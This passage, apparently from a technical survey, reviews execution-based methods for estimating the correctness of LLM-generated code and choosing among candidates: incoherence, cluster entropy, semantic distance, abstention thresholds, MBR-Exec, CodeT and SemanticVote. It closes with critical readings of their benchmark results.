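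Detection rates varied widely between models. On HumanEval, they ranged from 92% for Llama 3.1 8B down to 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The two Claude models had the lowest errors, about 6%, but their programs hardly ever disagreed. For Claude 4 Opus, the mean error was 6.3% over all tasks and 6.0% over the tasks without disagreement, so a user learned almost nothing from agreement. Detection was higher for some other strong models. Comparison revealed over 70% of the faulty tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had errors of 8% to 9%. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the detection rate for a current model could fall anywhere in this range.

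Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models, once by the share of tasks with no measured error and once by the share with no measured incoherence. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation (1 means the same order) of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. The researchers conclude that incoherence can replace reference programs in such evaluations. This seems reasonable for comparing models that nobody has tuned to the measure. But the generator that always prints zero would come first in the incoherence ranking, so developers could easily game a public leaderboard based on incoherence.

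### Entropy over behavioural clusters

A tester who only asks whether any disagreement exists treats a pool with one dissenting program like a pool in which all ten differ. A graded score distinguishes between them. The simplest one is the share of programs in the largest cluster. Another is entropy, which also takes the smaller clusters into account. If cluster $s$ contains a share $p_s$ of the programs, the entropy is

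$$H = -\sum_s p_s \ln p_s$$

Ten programs in one cluster have an entropy of 0. Two clusters of five give 0.69, clusters of seven, two and one give 0.80, and ten programs that all behave differently give 2.30. The 5–5 pool has lower entropy than the 7–2–1 pool, even though its largest cluster is smaller, because its programs show only two behaviours instead of three.

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, tested how well entropy predicts correctness on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. They generated 12 programs per problem with each of seven models and clustered the programs by their outputs on generated inputs. The correlation between entropy across these clusters and the average share of hidden tests passed was between −0.60 and −0.74, so higher entropy went with worse programs. Entropy computed from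 token probabilities, without clustering, was much less reliable, and for three of the seven models it correlated positively with correctness.

They also compared ways of forming the clusters. On the four models in this comparison, clusters based on execution predicted correctness better than clusters based on text and structure, on a language model's vector representation of the code, or on symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths using unknowns instead of concrete inputs. This supports running the programs where possible. Symbolic execution could in principle prove two programs equivalent, but it often timed out on complex programs, and without extra instructions it tried impossible inputs such as arrays of negative length.

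### How far apart the clusters are

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so a program that differs from the majority on one input in ten raises entropy as much as a program that differs on all ten. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) therefore measures the distance $d_{ij}$ between two clusters as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. An input counts fully if one program fails and the other does not. It counts as 0.8 if both fail with different errors and 0.6 if both fail with the same error, since the same error message can have different causes.

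They combine the distances into two scores:

$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c} p_i\,d_{ci}$$

SDE compares all clusters with one another, while DSDE compares the other clusters only with cluster $c$, which contains the first program generated, the one a user would normally see.

Suppose ten programs form clusters of seven, two and one. The cluster of two differs from the largest on one input in ten, and the single program differs from all the others on every input. Then SDE is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.104. If the first program belongs to the largest cluster, DSDE is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. If the first program is the single program, DSDE rises to 0.9, while SDE stays the same.

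He and colleagues tested four models on LiveCodeBench with ten programs and ten inputs per task. Each score in the table is the probability that a measure gives a failed first program a higher uncertainty than a successful one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | First program correct | DSDE | SDE | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
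| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 are encouraging because they show that disagreement can still reveal failures in a model that solves most of the tasks. The method also takes little compute. Three programs and three inputs gave a score of 0.78 for GPT-4o mini, and using more than ten of either gave no measurable gain. DSDE reached only 0.67 on BigCodeBench, where many tasks have several valid outputs and exact comparison fails, even after He and colleagues changed how they formed the clusters.

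However, SDE's large advantage over incoherence is hard to explain. If no program fails, two programs drawn at random from a pool differ on a random input with probability $2 \times \text{SDE}$. SDE is then exactly half the pool's incoherence on those inputs, so both measures rank tasks the same way. The gap must come from how He and colleagues handled errors, chose inputs or implemented incoherence. They describe incoherence as a yes-or-no comparison with the dominant behaviour, which differs from Valentin and colleagues' definition.

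The comparison with entropy in He et al. is also incomplete. They used a version in which a language model judges which programs are equivalent, and it scored between 0.61 and 0.69. They did not report entropy over their own execution clusters, so their results do not show how much information the distances add beyond the cluster sizes.

### Adding a second model

None of these scores can detect an error that every program in the pool shares. Wei and colleagues address this by drawing the pool from two models, hoping that the second does not make the same mistake. In one of their examples, three programs from Qwen3-8B contain the same error, so their entropy is zero. The programs from GLM4-9B are wrong in a different way, so the combined entropy correctly marks the task as uncertain.

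For the combined score, they average the models' cluster shares and compute the entropy of the average. The result splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{combined}} = \text{average entropy within each model} + \text{disagreement between the models}$$

If each model always repeats one behaviour and the two behaviours differ, the first part is zero and the second is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Wei and colleagues then used entropy to decide whether to accept a program. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 5% of the wrong programs, then counted how many correct ones it accepted. Each pool contained 12 programs, either all from one model or six from each of two models.

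| Main model | Second model | Correct programs accepted, one model | Correct programs accepted, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% | 60% |

The gains are large, even for two models of the same family. But a mixed pool can produce a different final program, so the percentages in the last two columns do not refer to exactly the same set of correct programs. The 53.4% improvement in the summary of the work is a relative increase in the share of right decisions, from 0.41 to 0.63, for Qwen3-Coder-30B with the limit on wrong programs set at 10%.

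The benefit was smaller for the strongest models. Pairing Qwen3-Coder-485B with gpt-oss-120B changed the correlation between entropy and correctness only from −0.63 to −0.66.

### Declining to answer

A system can apply a threshold to any of these scores, returning a program if the candidates agree enough and abstaining otherwise. For each task, Ravuri and Amarasinghe generated 50 programs with GPT-4o and 50 with Claude 3 Haiku, had GPT-4o write the test inputs, and clustered the programs by their outputs. Their system returns a program from the largest cluster if that cluster's share of the programs reaches a threshold $\tau$.

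They also give a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a behaviour has a true share $C$ among the programs the generator could write, with $C$ below the threshold. The probability that it reaches the threshold by luck in a sample of $n$ programs is at most

$$e^{-n D(\tau \| C)} \quad\text{with}\quad D(\tau \| C) = \tau \ln\frac{\tau}{C} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-C}$$

For $n = 100$, $\tau = 0.57$ and $C = 0.37$, the bound is about 0.0003. Ravuri and Amarasinghe give one in a million for a gap of 0.2 between $\tau$ and $C$, but that holds only when the shares are close to 0 or 1. More importantly, the bound concerns only how common a behaviour is. If 90% of the generator's programs share a wrong behaviour, that behaviour will pass the threshold almost every time, and even more reliably with a larger sample.

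The practical results come from LiveCodeBench. Ravuri and Amarasinghe removed seven of the 219 tasks because these had several valid answers. They then chose thresholds that kept errors within 0%, 1% or 2%. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Error limit | Correct programs returned | Wrong programs returned | Tasks left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 (15.6%) | 0 | 179 |
| 1% | 54 (25.5%) | 1 or 2 | 156 or 157 |
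| 2% | 78 (36.8%) | 3 or 4 | 130 or 131 |
| No threshold | 108 (50.9%) | 104 | 0 |

A user who tolerates three or four wrong programs gets more than twice as many correct ones as a user who tolerates none. Without a threshold, the user gets 30 more correct programs but also about a hundred more wrong ones.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe's limits must be shares of all 212 tasks, although the paper describes them as error rates among the returned programs. At the 1% limit, the system returned 54 correct programs. It must also have returned at least one wrong program, because otherwise the 0% limit would have allowed all 54 as well, and one wrong program in 55 is already 1.8%. At the 2% limit, between 3.7% and 4.9% of the returned programs were wrong, still far below the 65% error rate of a single random program.

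They also chose the thresholds on the same tasks they used to report the results, so new tasks would probably produce more errors. Even without this problem, 33 correct programs out of 33 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence.

A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. Ravuri and Amarasinghe set a separate threshold for each of five models, so that each model solved about as many tasks as it would in a single attempt. At these thresholds, GPT-4o returned a wrong program for 4.1% of the tasks. GPT-4.1, which is newer and more accurate, did so for 9.5%.

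In 52 tasks, nearly half of those where the largest cluster was wrong, the programs used a valid approach but were too slow for the official tests. Comparing outputs on small inputs cannot detect this problem, because slow and fast programs return the same results.

A system can also pass an uncertain task to a stronger model instead of leaving it unanswered. Wei and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B write five programs each and revise them using each problem's few public tests. They scored each task by the share of programs that passed these tests, minus a penalty for entropy. If the score was below a threshold, they passed the task to the larger Qwen3-Coder-485B.

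| Threshold | Answered by the small models | Wrong among these, per 100 tasks | Solved in the end | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 14.7 | 79.2% | 1.90 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 5.5 | 86.1% | 2.47 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 4.1 | 86.5% | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 2.9 | 86.7% | 3.25 |

(The cost is in millions of teraFLOPs, a count of arithmetic operations.)

The large model alone, with 20 programs per problem and the same kind of revision, solved 87.7% at a cost of 7.03. The threshold of 0.3 came within two points of this for about a third of the cost. Raising the threshold to 0.5 roughly halved the wrong answers from the small models but solved only 0.6% more of the tasks. By these figures, the small models had already solved about 82% of the extra tasks that the higher threshold passed to the large model, which solved about 86% of them.

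## Selecting a program by agreement in behaviour

A system can use a threshold on agreement to decide whether to answer, but it still has to choose which program to return. Consensus selection does this by running the candidate programs and comparing their behaviour. Most published methods follow the same steps and differ mainly in the rule for choosing a program from the results.

### The procedure

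1. Sample several candidates for the task.
2. Drop the candidates that are not valid programs.
3. Obtain a set of test inputs.
4. Run every candidate on every input in a sandbox, an isolated process with limits on time and memory.
5. Record each candidate's execution fingerprint.
6. Apply an aggregation rule, which groups or scores the candidates by their fingerprints.
7. Break any ties and return one program.

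A higher sampling temperature in step 1 gives more varied programs. This helps pass@k, which needs only one correct program in the pool, but it can hurt a vote, which needs the correct behaviour to be common. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) chose among 25 programs from an early Codex model and recommended a temperature below 0.5, because results on Python and SQL tasks fell sharply as the temperature approached 1. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used 0.8 with 100 programs per task on HumanEval and MBPP, and Jiang and colleagues used 0.8 with 50 programs from Gemini models. The best setting probably depends on the model and the size of the pool.

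Dropping invalid programs early saves computation and keeps them from skewing the vote. Programs that do not parse fail on every input in the same way, so they would share a fingerprint and could form the largest cluster.

The inputs can come from a language model, a fuzzer or examples in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that the source of the inputs matters more than the aggregation rule.

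The sandbox is necessary because a generated program may loop forever, use up the memory or delete files. Shi and colleagues stopped each run after ten seconds, and Jiang and colleagues after five. Running the programs takes much less time than generating them. For Jiang and colleagues, 2,500 runs per task (50 programs on 50 inputs) took 10 to 30 seconds, while the calls to the model took 90 to 700 seconds.

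When recording results, the system has to ignore differences that do not matter. Jiang and colleagues round decimal numbers to six places and store the type of an error without its message, which can vary between runs. DiffCodeGen, the tool presented in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), strips trailing spaces and ignores warnings from successful runs. It also converts every output to text, which makes the number 1 and the string "1" look the same. That difference can matter to a caller, and Jiang and colleagues' format preserves it.

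### Voting on exact behaviour

The simplest selection rule comes from work on reasoning problems. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a version for code can count matching fingerprints instead of matching answers.

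AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, was an early large-scale use of this method. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes sampling a massive number of programs, then filtering and clustering them to get a small set. In CodeT, Chen and colleagues replicated the clustering step by grouping programs by their outputs on generated inputs and ranking the groups by size.

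Let $o_{ik}$ be the result of candidate $i$ on input $k$, and let $f_i = (o_{i1}, \dots, o_{iK})$ be its fingerprint on $K$ inputs. Exact clustering gives each candidate the size of its cluster as a score:

$$V(i) = |\{j : f_j = f_i\}|$$

The system then returns a candidate with the highest score. SemanticVote, by Jiang and colleagues, works this way but gives priority to clusters in which every run succeeded.

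### Minimum Bayes risk

Another way to reach a vote comes from decision theory. Minimum Bayes risk selection returns the output with the lowest expected loss, which need not be the most probable one. Shi and colleagues applied it to execution results and called the method MBR-Exec. For a pool $\mathcal{P}$ of $N$ programs and a loss $\ell$ that measures how much two programs differ, it returns

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \ell(p,q)$$

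The sum needs no explicit probabilities, because the model generates likely behaviours more often and they therefore appear more often in the pool.

Shi and colleagues tried two losses. In both, the bracket equals 1 if the two programs give different results on input $x_k$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\ell_{\text{hard}}(p,q) = \max_k\, [\,p(x_k) \neq q(x_k)\,] \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{soft}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} [\,p(x_k) \neq q(x_k)\,]$$

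The hard loss is 1 if two programs differ on any input and 0 otherwise. If no program crashes, a candidate's hard losses add up to $N - V(i)$, so the candidate with the lowest total belongs to the largest exact cluster, and the hard version of MBR-Exec is the same rule as exact clustering. More generally, *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several selection methods published without reference to minimum Bayes risk are special cases of it.

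The soft loss counts the share of inputs on which two programs differ. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, use the equivalent score and call the method functional majority voting:

$$S(i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} [\,o_{ik} = o_{jk}\,]$$

The highest-scoring candidate is the medoid, the pool member with the smallest total distance to the others. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the same interpretation of minimum Bayes risk for text.

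Launer and colleagues give partial credit because they consider exact comparison brittle. If valid solutions differ on a single edge case, exact clustering splits their votes. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two losses, but they had at most three inputs per task, which made a difference unlikely to appear.

### Five programs, two winners

The rules can select different programs, as a small example shows. Five programs, A to E, run on three inputs. These programs are unrelated to the odd-numbers programs. The middle columns give the number of inputs on which each pair agrees.

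| Program | Results | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | – | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 1, 5, 4 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 1, 5, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 8 |
| E | 1, 5, 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 |

Exact clustering returns A or B, the only two programs with the same fingerprint. Summed agreement returns D, with a score of 8 against 7. No other program behaves exactly like D, but D gives the most common result on every input.

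D is the better choice if the programs tend to fail on isolated edge cases. If D's results of 1, 5, 3 are correct, each of the other four programs is wrong on just one input. D is also the better choice if the third input is invalid and the results on it are meaningless, because C, D and E agree on the other two inputs and outnumber A and B. Exact clustering splits this majority because of the invalid input, but summed agreement still returns one of its members.

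A or B is the better choice if C, D and E all misread the same point in the task, which would explain the shared 5. Two separately generated programs are unlikely to match on every input by chance, especially if the outputs are long lists instead of single digits, whereas D's combination of results appeared only once. Exact clustering is therefore more attractive when the inputs are valid and the outputs are detailed. It also suits users' needs, because a program that is right on most inputs still fails a test suite that requires all of them.

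The two rules can disagree only if no fingerprint has a majority. If more than half of the candidates share a fingerprint, their result is the most common on every input, so they also have the highest summed score. Most pools in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues had a majority fingerprint. On average, the largest cluster held 38 to 48 of the 50 candidates, which helps explain why the researchers found no significant difference between exact clustering and summed agreement.

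Launer and colleagues also tried taking the most common result on each input separately. In the example, this gives 1, 5, 3, which matches D's fingerprint. In other pools, the combined results may not match any program. For example, three programs that return (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) give the combination (1, 1, 1), which none of them produces. Launer and colleagues therefore use this variant to set training targets rather than to choose a program.

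### Joint agreement with generated tests

CodeT adds a second source of evidence by having the model write tests with expected outputs. The prompt contains the function's header, a placeholder body, a comment with an instruction to check the function's correctness, and the word `assert`. The model completes the assertion with an input and an expected output. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 completions per task and took up to five tests from each, for a maximum of 500 tests.

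CodeT then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. If a group contains the programs $S_x$ and they pass the tests $S_y$, its score is

$$f(S) = |S_x| \times |S_y|$$

and CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score. The idea comes from RANSAC, an algorithm that finds a pattern in noisy data by looking for the hypothesis that the most data points support. It rests on the assumptions that the model samples programs and tests independently and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance.

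Multiplying the number of programs in a group by the number of generated tests they pass can correct for bad tests. In one HumanEval task, the function has to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226 tests, while a group of 61 correct programs passed only 218. The correct group still scored higher, with 13,298 against 6,780. In another task, the wrong group scored higher. Four programs that misread an ambiguous phrase passed 138 tests and scored 552, while three correct programs passed 158 and scored 474.

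The five-program example shows the same weakness. Suppose the model writes one test per input, with the correct expected outputs 1, 5 and 3. D passes all three tests and scores 1 × 3 = 3. A and B each pass two tests, so as a group they score 2 × 2 = 4. C and E also score 4 as a group, so D comes last although it is the only correct program. A single program can beat a pair only if it passes more than twice as many tests.

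C and E are in the same group even though they return 4 and 9 on the third input, because a pass/fail fingerprint records only that both are wrong. Comparing their outputs would have separated them.

### Clustering by distance

DiffCodeGen falls between exact clustering and summed agreement. The distance between two programs is the share of their common inputs on which they give different results. Each program starts in its own cluster. The tool repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members until only two remain, then returns the medoid of the larger one. Programs that differ on a few edge cases can therefore end up in the same cluster, and programs in the smaller cluster do not affect which medoid is chosen.

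This rule gives no definite answer for the five programs. A and B merge first, at distance 0. Four pairs of clusters are then tied at a distance of 1/3. If D joins A and B next, the larger cluster is A, B and D, and its medoid is A or B. If C and D merge instead, the larger cluster is C, D and E, and all three tie as medoid. The rule can therefore select any of the five programs, depending on the order in which the software processes ties.

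He and colleagues tested one to five clusters on 511 tasks, with 18 programs per task from GPT-4.1 nano. Two clusters gave the best result, with 54.4% of tasks solved. A single cluster, which amounts to summed agreement, gave 53.4%, or about five fewer tasks. They also argue for two clusters because with three or more, the largest cluster never contained 90% of the programs, but this is true of any 18 programs, since dividing them into three clusters leaves at most 16 (89%) for the largest.

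### Crashes and timeouts

A program can crash because it has a bug or because the input is invalid. For example, if the task is to sum a list and a generated input is `None`, most correct programs will raise an error.

The strictest treatment discards every candidate that fails on any input. A single invalid input can eliminate all the correct programs, and sometimes the whole pool, so this filter is riskier with generated inputs. Launer and colleagues use it, but they ran their experiments on the benchmark's own inputs, where a crash is much more likely to be a real fault.

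Jiang and colleagues compared such a filter with SemanticVote, which includes the type of error in the fingerprint. SemanticVote returns a program from the largest cluster without errors or, if there is none, from the largest cluster overall. When at least one candidate passes the filter, the two methods make the same choice, apart from small differences in how they compare values. But SemanticVote solved 19 to 51 percentage points more of the tasks in each of 18 set-ups, so in roughly a fifth to a half of the tasks, every candidate must have failed on at least one of the 50 inputs.

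SemanticVote's preference for error-free clusters can make it choose a wrong program over a correct majority. Suppose 49 correct programs raise an error on an invalid input and one wrong program returns 0 for every input. The wrong program forms the only error-free cluster, so SemanticVote selects it. The same can happen if the task description requires an error for some inputs. Choosing the largest cluster overall would avoid this, as long as the system still excludes programs that fail on every input.

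Other methods give a partial penalty for errors. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which uses consensus to select training data, keeps candidates that run without error on at least 80% of the tests, so one bad input does not rule out a candidate. Jiang and colleagues also tested weighted voting, in which each candidate's vote equals the share of inputs on which it ran successfully.

MBR-Exec never counts a failed run as matching another run, even one that also failed, so broken programs cannot form a consensus. Under the hard loss, however, a single input on which every program fails makes all the programs count as different from each other, and the selection then depends only on the tie-break. The soft loss adds an equal penalty to every program for that input, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

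*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) treats a failed run as missing evidence and compares two programs only on inputs where both succeed. This makes grouping harder, because a program with the results (1, error) is compatible with both (1, 2) and (1, 3), even though those two differ on the second input. *CoSPlay* therefore adds a program to a group only if it is compatible with every member.

A program that fails on most inputs would still be compatible with almost anything, so they do not rank the groups by size. They give a group $G$ the score

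$$\sum_{i \in G}\; \sum_{\substack{j \in G \\ j \neq i}}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{ij}^{(k)}$$

where $a_{ij}^{(k)}$ is 1 if programs $i$ and $j$ both succeed on input $k$ with the same result, and 0 otherwise. Without errors, a group of $n$ programs scores $n(n-1)K$, so the largest group wins as usual. DiffCodeGen has no such safeguard. If two programs have only one input in common and agree on it, their distance is 0.

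Whether a program times out depends on the machine as well as the code, so two correct programs that run close to the limit can receive different fingerprints by chance. Smaller inputs reduce this risk, but they also make it harder to detect programs that are too slow for the task.

### Breaking ties

Programs in an exact cluster have given the same results on every input, so the system needs another criterion for choosing between them. SemanticVote returns the shortest, on the principle that a simpler explanation is preferable. A shorter program is also easier to read and less likely to contain unnecessary code.

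But a program can be short because it omits a necessary step. In the odd-numbers example, the faulty `return sum(lst[::2])` was in the same cluster as the two correct programs after two inputs. It was the shortest of the three, so SemanticVote would have returned it. Choosing the shortest program is safe only if the inputs have already separated such faulty programs from the correct ones.

When programs tie, MBR-Exec returns the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This tends to favour short programs, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Wu and colleagues prefer the candidate with the most successful runs and, if several have equally many, the one with the highest average probability per token. Averaging removes most of the effect of length.

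Ties between clusters are more serious because programs in different clusters behave differently. DiffCodeGen chooses arbitrarily between two clusters of equal size. A system could instead sample more candidates, look at generated tests or decline to answer.

### Inputs alone or expected outputs

Generating only inputs is simpler because the model has to produce a valid list or number but does not have to work out the answer, since the results come from running the candidates. Inputs alone are enough when the correct behaviour is the most common one in the pool, but they cannot identify a correct program when a wrong behaviour is more common, because all the evidence comes from the candidates.

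Expected outputs can support a correct minority or settle a tie, but only if they are right often enough. Chen and colleagues call a test toxic if it rewards the wrong behaviour, meaning that some generated program passes it and the reference solution fails it. Writing tests also takes a lot of compute when problems are long. For this reason, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used 100 test-writing samples per task on an extended HumanEval but only 20 on LiveCodeBench in its comparison with CodeT.

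*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a tool that reverses CodeT's purpose by using agreement between programs and tests to discard invalid tests. Hu and colleagues ask the model to solve each input several times and keep the test only if most of the answers agree. They then revise programs and tests in turn. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, this raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%. The filter also discards some of the inputs that best expose faults, because these are often the hardest for the model to solve.

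Their final selection combines both kinds of evidence. The system first keeps the programs that pass the most generated tests. If several remain, it runs them on new inputs without expected outputs and applies the consensus score above. This order works well when the tests are mostly correct. Otherwise, the first step can eliminate the correct programs before the vote.

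## What selection by agreement gains

How large a gain looks depends on the baseline. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 programs for each of its tasks from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at a low thinking level, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers. SemanticVote then chose one program per task and solved 92.1% of the tasks. The same experiment supports four very different statements about its gain:

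| Baseline | Tasks solved | SemanticVote's difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority voting" that discards every program with an error | 51.8% | +40.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 75.6% | +16.5 |
| First valid program in the pool | 90.9% | +1.2 |
| Perfect choice from the pool | 93.9% | −1.8 |

Greedy decoding takes one call, and many users would run it by default. The first valid program is the first one in the pool that parses, so finding it takes little more than one call. Some studies instead use the average accuracy of the samples as the baseline, which is what a user can expect from picking a program at random. A perfect choice from the pool gives the highest accuracy that any selection rule can reach.

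Greedy decoding did much worse here than a sampled program from the same model. One likely reason is that the greedy baseline keeps its only output even when that output does not parse. If so, a user could get most of the 16.5 points by asking again whenever the code is invalid.

### SemanticVote on 18 configurations

The full study, from May 2026, covers three preview Gemini models at three thinking levels on HumanEval+ and on MBPP+, an extended MBPP with 378 tasks. To produce the 50 inputs for each task, the model described ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and wrote five examples of each. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

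| Model | Thinking | HumanEval+, greedy | First valid | SemanticVote | MBPP+, greedy | First valid | SemanticVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro | Low | 93.9 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | Medium | 93.9 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| 3.1 Pro | High | 93.9 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| 3 Flash | Low | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| 3 Flash | Medium | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
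| 3 Flash | High | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| 3.1 Flash Lite | Low | 75.6 | 90.9 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| 3.1 Flash Lite | Medium | 75.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| 3.1 Flash Lite | High | 75.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

(Some values repeat because the researchers ran greedy decoding once per model and reused the result at every thinking level. They did the same for the first valid program on HumanEval+.)

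Sampling 50 programs and voting with SemanticVote was hardly better than taking the first program that parses, with an average gain of 0.6 points on HumanEval+ and a loss of 0.3 points on MBPP+.

Greedy decoding beat SemanticVote in five of the nine MBPP+ configurations. The largest differences were 4.2 points for Flash at high thinking and 3.4 at medium. Jiang and colleagues explain that sampling at a temperature of 0.8 makes individual programs worse, and that selection cannot return a better program than the pool contains.

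Their main result is a gap of 19 to 52 points between the best execution-based rule and "majority voting". This gap comes from a weak baseline, because their majority vote applies the strict error filter described earlier and returns nothing if no program passes it. Returning the first valid program in those cases would close most of the gap. Even grouping programs by syntax tree, without running them, solved 95.7%, 94.5% and 90.9% of HumanEval+ in three configurations where this majority vote solved 75.0%, 65.9% and 51.8%.

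The study also compared SemanticVote with weighted voting and MBR-Exec on the same programs and inputs. SemanticVote never differed from weighted voting by more than 0.79 points or from MBR-Exec by more than 1.22, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers tested significance with a paired bootstrap, in which they sampled the benchmark's tasks with replacement 10,000 times and calculated the difference between two rules on each sample.

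The rules may still differ, but any real difference is small on these benchmarks. For Flash Lite at low thinking on MBPP+, the 95% interval runs from 2.12 points in favour of weighted voting to 0.26 points in favour of SemanticVote. Weighted voting was ahead in all six Flash Lite configurations, but by only one to three tasks.

### Better inputs matter more than better rules

Jiang and colleagues then kept the same 100 candidates for each task and changed only the source of the inputs. The table gives SemanticVote's accuracy on the HumanEval+ tasks for which all four sources produced inputs.

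| Source of inputs | 3.1 Pro, low (139 tasks) | 3 Flash, medium (142 tasks) | 3.1 Flash Lite, low (164 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with kinds of input listed first | 99.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Model, asked directly for inputs | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Random values of the right type | 94.2% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 95.0% | 86.6% | 90.9% |

Across the three selection rules, having the model list the kinds of input before writing the inputs gained up to 8.5 points over using random values and up to 11.3 over using the examples in the prompt. It gained only 0.6 to 2.1 points over asking the model for inputs directly, so most of the benefit comes from having a model write the inputs. For any one source of inputs, the three rules were within 1.4 points of each other.

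Poor inputs can make voting worse than not voting. The first valid program from Flash failed only six of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, so it solved at least 136 of the 142 in this comparison. SemanticVote, using the prompt's examples as inputs, solved 123. The tie-break may be responsible, since it picks the shortest program in a cluster, which can be a faulty one that the inputs failed to separate from correct programs.

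A few good inputs are enough. For Flash at medium thinking, accuracy on HumanEval+ was 95.1% with five inputs, 96.3% with ten or 20, and 97.0% with 30 or 50. The total gain was three tasks, and some of it may be noise, since the main experiment solved one task fewer (96.3%) with the same settings and 50 inputs.

### Missing programs and missed programs

A wrong result is a generation failure if the pool contains no correct program, and a selection failure if it contains one but the rule returns an incorrect one. For SemanticVote, generation failures averaged 2.8% of tasks on HumanEval+ and 3.9% on MBPP+. Its selection failures averaged 1.8% and 2.7%, while those for weighted voting were 1.5% and 2.5%.

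The three rules scored so similarly because, on these averages, even a perfect rule could have gained only two or three points. For 3.1 Pro at low thinking on HumanEval+, SemanticVote reached the ceiling of 98.8%.

SemanticVote's 119 selection failures across the 18 configurations occurred on only 52 different problems, 34 of which caused failures in more than one configuration. On the failed problems, the largest cluster held an average of 25.6 of the 50 programs, compared with 38 to 48 normally, so weak agreement was a warning sign of failure.

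Greedy decoding solved 88 of the 119 tasks. The pool contained a correct program in each of these cases, so poor pool quality cannot fully explain why greedy decoding sometimes wins. A system could also generate one greedy program and prefer its cluster when no behaviour has a clear majority. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it might lose other tasks that the vote now gets right.

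### Functional majority voting on harder tasks

LiveCodeBench leaves more room for selection than HumanEval+. Launer and colleagues (April 2026) sampled 64 programs per task from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.6. On version 6 of LiveCodeBench, the average sample solved 30.8% of the tasks, functional majority voting solved 41.2%, and perfect selection would have solved 48.9%. Voting therefore achieved 10.4 of the 18.1 percentage points that perfect selection would have gained over a random pick, or 57%.

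This result is much stronger than a comparison with a failed vote, because the average sample comes from the same pool. However, Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs, which a user would not have, so that the quality of generated inputs would not affect the results. On these inputs, the filter for crashes and timeouts removes only programs that were certain to fail the final tests. They do not report how much the filter alone gained.

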